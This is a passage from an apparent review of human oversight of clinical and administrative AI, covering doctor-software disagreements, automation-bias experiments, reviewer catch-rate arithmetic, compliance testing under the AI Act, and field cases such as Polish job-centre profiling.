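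Good evidence for the software is therefore not enough to settle a patient's treatment. A manufacturer following ISO 14971 judges a device's residual risk for all its expected patients before the sale. In the 2020 article, the doctor and patient discuss the residual risk for that patient, and two patients with the same diagnosis may reasonably choose differently. Better evidence can even make this discussion more necessary. For example, if a system shows that surgery and medication have almost equal prospects, the doctor will find it hard to justify choosing for the patient.

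The authors also object to calling a doctor's disagreement "deviance", because the word implies one right course of action. They expect uncertainty to remain part of medicine however good the software becomes, and they want doctors to have the competence and resources to assess, avoid and take risks responsibly.

Deliberation reduces risk only if it changes the patient's care, for example by leading to another scan or closer observation. Otherwise the patient faces the same risk, although he now knows about it and may have accepted it. That has value, but a hospital couldn't count it as a reduction in harm.

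### A doctor who disagrees

Suppose a newer version of the X-ray software also recommends treatment. A man with emphysema, a lung disease, comes to the hospital short of breath. The software reports a collapsed lung and recommends a chest drain. His doctor thinks the dark area on the image is a bulla, a large pocket of air that emphysema can cause. A drain could puncture it and collapse the lung. The man is stable, and a CT scan in an hour would probably show whether the lung has already collapsed.

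Without the software, the doctor would order the scan. Now, if she orders it, she has to explain why she delayed a recommended treatment, and if the man gets worse while he waits, his record will show that the software had recommended the drain. If she inserts the drain and harms him, she can point to the recommendation, so following the software is safer for her even if it is worse for the patient.

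The first condition requires the hospital to look at the evidence. Suppose it has followed up 100 cases (the figures are invented) in which doctors and the software disagreed. The software was right in 70 of them, but in only nine of the 20 in which the patient had emphysema. The relevant context is a patient with emphysema, so although the overall figure seems to put the burden of proof on the doctor, she should not have to defend the scan any more than the drain. But 20 cases are too few for her to be confident that her own reading is better.

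She then discusses the remaining risk with the patient, including both explanations, the software's record with emphysema, and the dangers of draining and of waiting. Together they decide which risk he takes until the scan, which will remove most of the uncertainty. He may agree to wait. If he nearly died of a collapsed lung last year, he may agree only if a drain is ready beside the bed and someone is watching him.

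For the 80 patients without emphysema, the software was right 61 times, or about three in four. A doctor who disagrees with it about one of these patients has more to explain, but may be able to. For example, she might see that the line the software took for the edge of the lung continues beyond the chest, so it must be a fold of skin. Even in this group, the doctors were right in the other 19 cases, and if they had been required to follow the software, they would have treated all 19 patients wrongly.

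### Reasons for overruling the software

Kempt and colleagues analyse conflicts between doctors and diagnostic software with an example from breast cancer diagnosis. The doctor makes a mistake when she records one patient's earlier treatment wrongly, so her plan conflicts with the software's correct one. The software malfunctions when it misreads another patient's images and reports advanced cancer in a woman without symptoms. For a third patient, the doctor finds no cancer and the software finds an early one, and both readings are defensible. Only this last conflict is a disagreement, and Kempt and colleagues call it meaningful only if the doctor can understand how the software reached its result. The distinction is useful when a hospital reviews its cases, but it helps less when a doctor is treating a patient, because she often can't tell a malfunction from a disagreement until a follow-up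 scan comes back.

They also misread the 2020 article as calling conflicting diagnoses a "misnomer", and so claim it denies that such disagreements can cause conflict. The article applies that word to "deviance", and it expresses concern about the pressure on a doctor who disagrees.

Kempt and colleagues argue that the doctor must remain the only decision-maker and has a "prerogative to be wrong". But she needs reasons to reject a reasonable diagnosis from the software, just as she would to reject a colleague's second opinion. They admit that this shifts the burden of justification towards her, though on ethical grounds and not because the software's diagnoses are better than hers. In their conclusion, however, they say their analysis does not shift that burden. The admission is more accurate, because having to give reasons is a burden. It is a fair one if the software has had good results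 with similar patients.

Scholars disagree about whether the doctor has to understand the software's reasoning. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) takes a more practical view than Kempt and colleagues. It holds that a treatment has to serve the patient, and that the medical reason it does so is ethically irrelevant. An explanation is still useful if it helps the doctor notice that her patient belongs to a group for which the software works poorly. The emphysema case supports this view, since the doctor needed the figure of nine in 20 but could manage without the software's calculation.

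The same article values a doctor's freedom to decide only as a means to the patient's benefit. If software demonstrably leads to better decisions for a patient, the doctor has no right to ignore it, though she may reject its advice if she has arguments that it is wrong for that patient. To exercise this freedom, she needs adequate information about the software, the competence to combine its output with other evidence and the patient's wishes, and working conditions that let her depart from its advice. Without legal protection, recommendations could become "quasi-commands" because doctors fear being sued for departing from them.

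### The patient as a reasoner

In the 2020 article, patients join the discussion once the evidence is available. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, want patients to help interpret that evidence. They criticise ethicists for restricting patients to narrow tasks, such as co-managing data. This is a little unfair to Braun and colleagues, who also want patients to deliberate on remaining risk, but Salloch and Eriksen's proposal does go further. It draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who interprets Kant as saying that people reason together as "fellow workers", each open to correction by the others.

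The patient doesn't need medical expertise for this. The man with emphysema might ask whether the computer was given information about his illness, and the doctor might then realise that it was given only the image. Salloch and Eriksen also discuss programs that predict who will misuse opioids. A doctor who trusts such a prediction over what the patient tells her may deny pain relief to someone who needs it. If she treats the patient's account as evidence, and not only as a statement of what he wants, she has a reason to question the score.

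Salloch and Eriksen expect patients' questions to reduce automation bias, because a doctor who has to explain her decision to the patient will think harder about it. The evidence for this is weak. They report that making users more accountable has done little to reduce automation bias. They think a conversation with a patient would put a different, more dynamic pressure on the doctor, but they offer no trial that tests this.

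They respond to the objection that their proposal asks too much of patients by distinguishing answering for one's reasoning from being liable for the outcome. A patient who helps interpret a result doesn't become liable if the treatment fails, but this distinction doesn't help someone who is too frightened or ill to ask questions. Articulate patients may also get more careful decisions than others.

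Salloch and Eriksen are more convincing on explanations. What counts as an explanation depends on who receives it, so a patient may learn enough from a simple fact about the software's design. The man with emphysema can understand, without knowing anything about neural networks, that the software will raise more false alarms if its developers tuned it to avoid missing collapsed lungs.

### No threshold and no account of misuse

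The 2020 article doesn't specify how good the evidence must be or how much better the software must perform. One hospital might consider 61 correct results in 80 disagreements sound evidence, while another might want several hundred cases and a controlled trial. The article also sets no upper limit on the risk that may remain. A patient can limit his own risk by refusing a treatment, but he can choose only among the options the hospital offers and has no say in whether it should have bought the software, so someone still has to judge beforehand whether the system is safe enough to use.

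The article also doesn't treat foreseeable misuse as a category. It proposes that regulators check a system's risk assessment, but it doesn't ask developers or hospitals to predict how busy staff will use the product. Kempt and colleagues come closer, because they expect some doctors to avoid conflict by waiting for the machine's diagnosis and agreeing with it, without ever forming their own. Others may stop proposing rare diagnoses, because being wrong has worse consequences when the software had suggested something else.

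In both cases, the doctor and the software agree, so nobody sees a reason to deliberate. This is a serious weakness in the 2020 proposal, which works best when disagreement makes the uncertainty visible. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that wrongly accepted confirmation from AI leads to errors in 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions.

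Omeljančiuk and colleagues set out five requirements for meaningful human control. Clinical judgement must take priority over the software's output. Nobody may force clinicians to follow an automated pathway. Decisions must be traceable and, as far as possible, explainable. Patients must know when AI contributes to their care. Clinicians must be free to choose which of the hospital's tools to use. They distinguish meaningful human control, which concerns whether using a system is appropriate for a particular patient, from the AI Act's concern with whether the system is safe to operate.

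The ban on forced automation is the most useful of the five against misuse, because it covers the layout of a screen as well as explicit orders. Suppose the radiologist can accept a finding with one click but has to write a two-minute justification whenever she disagrees. If she disagrees 15 times a day, she spends half an hour writing justifications. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want departing from the software to be as easy as accepting its output. A hospital can check this before the system goes into use.

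Omeljančiuk and colleagues differ from *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* on what should take priority when control and results conflict. Suppose doctors who are free to overrule the software treat 85 of 100 patients correctly, and a rule that they must always follow it would raise this to 90. If autonomy is only a means to the patient's benefit, the hospital has a strong case for the rule. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept a duty to consult an accurate tool but not a duty to defer to it, and would have the hospital drop a rule that prevents doctors from acting as moral agents. The five extra patients make this position hard to defend. A better solution might be to let doctors overrule the software for a stated reason and then measure whether those reasons are sound.

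### What 42 publications meant by the phrase

Two of the four authors of the 2020 article later examined how others use the concept. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, searched five databases for publications up to 27 September 2021 that combined the exact phrase "meaningful human control" with a health-related term. They found 583 records. After they removed duplicates, publications they couldn't access and those not in English or German, 398 remained, of which 39 dealt with health and actually used the concept. A second search, through 84 AI ethics guidelines that other researchers had collected, added three. (The review also mentions removing one duplicate when it merged the two sets, and presumably had already subtracted it from these figures.)

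The authors then coded 168 passages in the 42 publications, which included the 2020 article. They found no stated purpose for the control in 124 passages. The most common stated purposes were compliance with ethical or legal norms (23 passages) and the attribution of responsibility (22). Clinicians were named most often as the people exercising control, in 25 passages, and patients in only five. Eight of the 42 publications mentioned tracking and tracing. Hardly any discussed who should check whether meaningful control exists, and the only evaluator the review reports is executive authority, mentioned twice.

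The review concludes that health care does not yet have a robust concept of meaningful human control. The counts support this for the period up to 2021, but they only measure use of the phrase, so the search would have missed a paper that described good oversight in other words.

Hille and colleagues propose dividing meaningful human control into three activities, enabling, exercising and evaluating control, and repeating them as experience accumulates. The X-ray company and the hospital's managers enable control by providing a workable interface and enough time. The radiologist exercises it when she reads an image. The head of radiology evaluates it when he compares the software's marks with the finished reports. Evaluation is the most valuable addition to the 2020 article, because a hospital that doesn't evaluate its own cases would never discover the figure of nine in 20, and the doctor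 would have no evidence about her patient's context.

The review also warns of a "labelling gap", which occurs when people treat meaningful human control as proof that using a system is justified. For example, a hospital could give its doctors full control over software that it had no good reason to buy.

### Whether a patient may refuse

The 2026 papers disagree about how much say patients should have over the use of AI in their care. Linghua Yu (a different person from the Yu of the three categories) argues in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* (2026) that patients should know what AI does in their care, be able to decline or contest it where legally and clinically feasible, and be able to reach a human who can change the outcome. Yu adds that a right to refuse means little unless the hospital offers a reasonable alternative without AI. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue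 instead that informed consent covers the treatment but not the choice of diagnostic tools, which belongs to the clinician.

The man with emphysema could refuse the drain on either view. Yu's view would also let him ask for a doctor to read his X-ray without the software, if a doctor was available. Yu's position fits better with the 2020 article, which says that patients who share their data should know about alternative methods of diagnosis. But if the software is demonstrably better for patients like him, refusing it increases his risk, and his doctor should tell him so.

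### Emergencies and mass screening

Deliberation takes time and a patient who can take part. Suppose an unconscious woman arrives after a car accident with air trapped in her chest, which can stop her heart within minutes. If the doctor disagrees with the software about her X-ray, she can't help resolve the disagreement. The 2020 article mentions time pressure as a familiar difficulty in hospitals but makes no exception for it. However, it calls for "humans" to deliberate, "in particular" the clinician and the patient, so the emergency team could stand in for her, at least in the few seconds it has.

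Deliberating beforehand would be better. The hospital can collect evidence on how the software performs in emergencies and agree with its doctors and patient representatives on when staff should follow it. Salloch and Eriksen support decisions by such representative groups, though they don't expect these decisions to replace judgement in individual cases. The policy still wouldn't include the woman's own wishes, because it can only reflect what most patients would probably want.

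Hille and colleagues quote a paper on surgical robots by Ficuciello and colleagues, which suggests that doctors may have to abandon meaningful human control in some emergencies for the patient's good. Yu does not assume that consent must always come first or that safety automatically overrides a patient's autonomy, and wants exceptions adapted to the risk. Yu would increase protection with the software's authority, the possible harm and the urgency, among other things. Urgency is hard to fit into this scheme, because a more urgent case would need more protection but leave less time to provide it.

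Mass screening leaves time for each decision but involves too many people for staff to talk to each one. Suppose a breast screening programme uses software to help read the images of 10,000 women. A ten-minute conversation with each woman about the remaining risk would take almost 1,700 hours. Talking only to the 400 women recalled for more tests would take about 67 hours. But if 60 of the 10,000 have cancer and the programme recalls 52 of them, the other eight are among the 9,600 women who receive a reassuring letter. Nobody discusses the remaining risk with those eight, although they most need to know about it.

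The programme could explain in its invitation how many cancers it misses and what part the software plays. This would let each woman decide whether to attend, and might make her more likely to see a doctor if she later finds a lump. But it wouldn't let her influence the most important choice, how suspicious an image must look before the programme recalls someone. If a lower threshold led to 700 recalls and found 56 cancers, four more women would get an early diagnosis and 296 more healthy women would have further tests. Doctors and patients can deliberate on that trade-off, but they have to do it for everybody at once, when the programme sets the threshold.

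## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

How much risk a human reviewer removes depends on her catch rate, the share of the system's errors that she notices and corrects. A hospital seldom knows this rate, because it may never learn of the errors its reviewers miss. Researchers can measure it in an experiment, since they know which outputs are wrong. In many of these experiments, professionals accepted a large share of the wrong outputs, sometimes after giving the right answer themselves.

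### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an assistant called CORA. CORA uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to search medical literature and give an answer with citations. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

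In 48 cases, CORA gave a wrong answer after a physician had answered correctly, and the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of them. Physicians kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the cases with convincing citations may also have been harder. Still, these physicians did check the sources, as users of such assistants are often told to do.

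Other researchers have planted the errors themselves. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of automation bias among physicians, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could all consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent in the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

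Participants didn't have to use the advice, but about 70 per cent in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but cannot show whether they would have done better without ChatGPT.

Harm was much rarer in a trial with a more accurate tool. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. Twelve observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is 0.2 per cent of all observations but equal to a tenth of the AI's errors. The pathologists may have missed more than 12 of the errors, because they could have made some of the same mistakes without the AI.

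Reviewers also differ in how much AI advice influences them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they reported less trust in them. The same article contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and mostly trusted their own judgement. Specialists who classify images in their own field can probably check the advice more easily. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points in both groups.

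An older study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, produced the most dramatic figures. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8 per cent of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7 per cent when it was right. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The AI was simulated, and a real product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would probably not stay in use for long. Chanda and colleagues have since found a similar weakness with a real model's own errors, though their physicians resisted wrong advice more often.

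### Recruiters and lenders who know that the AI discriminates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models on the results to predict who would do well. A "generic" model could use an applicant's gender and nationality, while a "fair" model could not.

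The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair model and a third with the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

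Participants followed the generic model as much as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The model influenced these overseers even though they knew its exact fault, which is more than the general awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for.

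Participants often overrode the recommendations, however. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. A bank therefore can't infer from frequent overrides that its loan officers are correcting discrimination, because the officers may be overriding the wrong recommendations.

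The payments complicate the result, because they gave participants in the hiring task a financial reason to follow the discriminatory model. This generic model predicted performance with 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the fair one. A bonus for fair decisions might have changed participants' behaviour. But many employers also reward performance, and participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. That conclusion is less certain, because those preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups.

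EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer guidance on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases. The proposals are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied risk scores for criminal defendants before Green published his criticism of oversight policies in 2022. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make participants' decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. Participants anchored on the score and reproduced the model's pattern in their decisions. The Joint Research Centre's experiment raises the same concern about professionals in recruitment and lending.

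### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The effect size was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely results are spread. If test scores had a standard deviation of ten points, people working with AI would score 2.3 points below the better of the two alone.

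The average combines gains and losses. People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models may therefore lead to worse outcomes. They add that Vaccaro's team found losses in tasks that involved a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Most of the oversight that the AI Act requires concerns decisions.

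*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work automatically as new experiments appear. AI agents search for studies, screen them and extract the results under a preregistered protocol. Its estimate is −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), so there is no sign in the newer studies that the problem is disappearing. However, the agents work with minimal human involvement and could misread a study without anyone noticing.

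Trials with doctors fit this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnoses. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), it brought no statistically significant improvement, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

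The better of the human or the AI alone is a demanding benchmark for the two working together. A hospital may benefit greatly from software that makes its doctors more accurate, even if the software alone would be more accurate still. But if the hospital counts the doctor as a safeguard against the software's errors, the right comparison is with the software alone.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

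Suppose an older version of the hypothetical X-ray software misses five in every hundred urgent images instead of three. Of 2,000 urgent images, it marks 1,900 and misses 100. A radiologist then reviews the images and can add or remove marks. She catches 60 of the 100 misses but wrongly removes 38 of the 1,900 correct marks (2 per cent). That leaves 78 urgent images unmarked (40 + 38), compared with 100 before her review.

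A colleague with less time catches only 20 per cent of the 100 misses and also wrongly removes 38 marks. This leaves 80 + 38 = 118 urgent images unmarked, 18 more than with no reviewer.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer catches more errors than the number of correct outputs she wrongly reverses. The catch rate must therefore exceed the wrongful override rate multiplied by the number of correct outputs for each error. Here there are 19 correct marks for each miss, and 19 times 2 per cent is 38 per cent. As the software improves, this minimum rises:

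| Urgent images missed, of 2,000 | Correct marks wrongly removed, at 2% | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | above 38% |
| 60 | about 39 | above 65% |
| 20 | about 40 | impossible |

With 20 misses, a radiologist who caught them all would still add more errors than she removed, unless she also became more careful about removing marks. This may help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was better than the people. The hospital could let her add marks but not remove them, although she could not then clear false alarms from the queue.

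The rule treats both kinds of error as equally harmful. If the software mostly misses small collapsed lungs and she wrongly removes marks from large ones, she needs an even higher catch rate. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to urgent patients, who move forward when she clears false alarms.

Chanda and colleagues' counts allow the same calculation, although they didn't set out to test their physicians as overseers of CORA. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and right in 644. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92, a catch rate of 34 per cent, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644, about 10 per cent. Although the physicians benefited from the assistant, their final answers contained 128 errors, 36 more than if they had simply copied CORA.

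### Which remedies worked

Explanations have not reliably helped reviewers catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which recommendations from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. It also notes that people defer more to output that is hard to verify, so an explanation is probably most useful if it makes verification easier. For example, an arrow pointing to the edge of a collapsed lung lets the radiologist check the finding herself. But the X-ray software would draw arrows only on the images it marks, so she would have no explanation to check when it missed a collapsed lung.

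The physicians in the 2025 trial were still influenced by AI errors after 20 hours of training, which is more than many hospitals would provide. The training may still have helped somewhat, but every participant received it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Sterz and colleagues, citing Green, describe the benefits of training and of adding confidence scores to outputs as inconsistent.

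Corrêa and colleagues recommended that overseers make their own check before seeing the output, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues always answered first, but they still abandoned a correct answer on 17 of the 48 questions where CORA then gave misleading advice. Neither study isolates how much deciding first protects against wrong advice. A hospital that records both answers can also see when the software changed a doctor's mind and whether the change helped.

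None of these trials compared people who were accountable for their decisions with people who weren't, so they neither confirm nor contradict the disappointing results that Salloch and Eriksen reported for accountability. The Joint Research Centre's participants had a financial incentive, but it depended on the applicants' performance and gave them no reason to look for discrimination.

The best result came from a warning about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings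 from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The planted errors may also have favoured the traffic light. Three other models can easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they may make the same mistake when the error is ChatGPT's own. The light would then be green, and the doctor would get no warning of the error.

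A different approach limits the reviewer's choices. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people decided more accurately when they had to choose from the set. This addresses the wrongful overrides in the X-ray calculation, because the person has fewer opportunities to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. However, nobody reviews the cases in which the system's only answer is wrong.

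### What short experiments leave out

Most of the evidence described here comes from a single short task. The physicians in the 2025 trial worked for 75 minutes, and the recruiters and lenders made 12 choices each. A radiologist who uses the same software for years may learn where it fails, or may stop looking closely after months without an error. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people encounter an algorithm many times.

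The participants also knew they were in a study. No patient suffered when a physician got a written case wrong, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals earned a few euros. People may be less careful when the stakes are so low, or more careful because they know someone will score their answers.

Errors planted in experiments are usually far more common than real ones. Wrong outputs made up half of the recommendations for one group in the 2025 trial and 30 per cent in the later part of the mammography study, but only 2.3 per cent in the pathology trial. A high error rate exaggerates the total harm. It could also exaggerate the share of errors that reviewers catch, because people who notice several errors become suspicious. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, includes some in which trust fell sharply after people saw the AI fail. In a hospital, a radiologist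 might go for weeks without noticing a collapsed lung that the AI had missed, so nothing would make her suspicious.

A provider can learn very little about foreseeable misuse from these experiments. Participants generally did the task they had agreed to do, in the time the researchers had planned. Nobody tested whether staff on a night shift would stop opening unmarked images, or whether a manager would tell them to stop, so these experiments can't be used to check the earlier estimate that a fifth of unmarked images would go unread. The Joint Research Centre came closest to testing misuse, because its participants kept using a model after the researchers told them it could lead them to discriminate.

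### Checklists or trials

Since catch rates vary so much between tasks and reviewers, a regulator can't assume that a new system's overseers are effective. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways to test this. An auditor could turn Article 14 into a checklist and ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Or the auditor could have overseers work with the system for a set period and measure whether they detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

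Checklists cost little and are familiar from product safety, but an organisation can satisfy every item without effective oversight. The Pakistani physicians would have met a checklist item on training, and the Joint Research Centre's participants would have met one on awareness. A longer checklist doesn't fully solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding items about the overseer's skills, job design or maximum shift length. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

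*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into detailed questions for companies that use LLMs to select job applicants. They include whether more than one person oversees each case, whether the interface offers alternative outputs instead of a single prediction, and whether recruiters' disagreements feed into updates of the system. These questions could lead a company to improve its design, but it could answer yes to all three without knowing how many unfair rankings its recruiters catch.

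Trials answer that question but cost much more. Langer and colleagues say that trials require experts in psychology or human-computer interaction to plan them and interpret the results. One study may not be enough, and findings from one workplace may not apply to another. A company might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Small businesses would find this especially difficult.

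Suppose the hospital in the X-ray example hides 20 old images of collapsed lungs among the unmarked ones, and its radiologists catch 12. The measured catch rate is 60 per cent, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent, and 39 is barely above the required 38 per cent. With 50 images and 30 catches, the range narrows to 46 to 72 per cent. The hospital would also need several hundred correctly marked images to estimate the rate of wrongful overrides. If that rate were 4 per cent instead of 2, the required catch rate would double to 76 per cent, and radiologists who catch 60 per cent would be adding errors.

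Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a trial where a checklist gives no clear answer. This is a reasonable compromise, but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be better to require a trial wherever the provider relies on the rate at which humans catch errors to call the remaining risk acceptable. Organisations can plan one using the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which has them write down the purpose, goals and risks of each oversight task. In its recruitment example, an AI that evaluates interviews may misjudge applicants when the audio is poor or when English isn't their first language, so a company that has recorded these risks knows to include such errors in its trial.

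Some requirements remain hard to test because people disagree about the right answer. An old X-ray with a confirmed collapsed lung has a right answer, but definitions of fairness conflict, so a recruiter who corrects a ranking under one definition may make it worse under another. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that a company produces afterwards. The company should therefore choose its definition of fairness and its minimum catch rate before the trial begins, and the regulator should be able to reject both.

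## Oversight in deployed systems: field records, failures and who answered for them

An agency that uses a system usually records what its staff decided but seldom finds out whether those decisions were right. Its records are therefore less precise than experimental data, but they cover decisions made under real pressures, such as a full waiting room or a manager who dislikes exceptions. After a serious failure, an inquiry may also establish what the person in control could have done and who took the blame.

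### Policies that assume oversight works

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green 2021, published in a law journal in 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful". These counts don't show how common each approach is, because Green searched for the documents and chose ten of them because they concern two controversial kinds of risk score. More importantly, none of the policies required agencies to test beforehand how well their staff would work with the algorithm.

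Much of the evidence he cites against these policies comes from experiments, but some comes from systems in use. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of their algorithm's errors. They had also heard the caller's report about the child, so they could compare the score with it.

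Green proposes that agencies show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the use in a public report, showing that it crosses no "red line", that the decision doesn't depend too much on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If staff were to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they could do so effectively. It might start with quick experiments on members of the public, repeat them with the officials who would do the work, and then monitor those officials once the algorithm was in use, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved the report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's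 approval before they use surveillance technology.

Where the evidence is missing, Green would generally leave the decision to people alone. He accepts that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately than officials, and people would suffer from the officials' mistakes in the meantime. The demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency that points to its staff as the safeguard is making a factual claim about them and is better placed than anyone else to test it.

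Green criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court for skipping this step in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it is allowed to change some sentences, and a court that allows this has to decide whether the score is good enough, even if judges keep their discretion.

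Some of Green's objections would remain even if oversight improved. If a surveillance system is unjust even when it is accurate, overseers who correct its errors leave the injustice in place and make the system harder to oppose.

### How often Polish clerks said no

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software turned 24 items of data into a score and proposed a profile. About 30 per cent of people ended up in the third profile, where local centres had little to offer them, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Clerks could reject the proposed profile, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under one case in 100. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*,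 put the figure below 4 per cent.

*Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the software failed basic methodological standards, although a ministry could present such a low rate as proof that it was good. The data about the unemployed were unreliable, and the ministry had fitted the formula to its prior assumptions. It wanted about 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others, and it tested versions of the formula until one produced roughly that split. Nobody had estimated how likely people in each profile were to find work.

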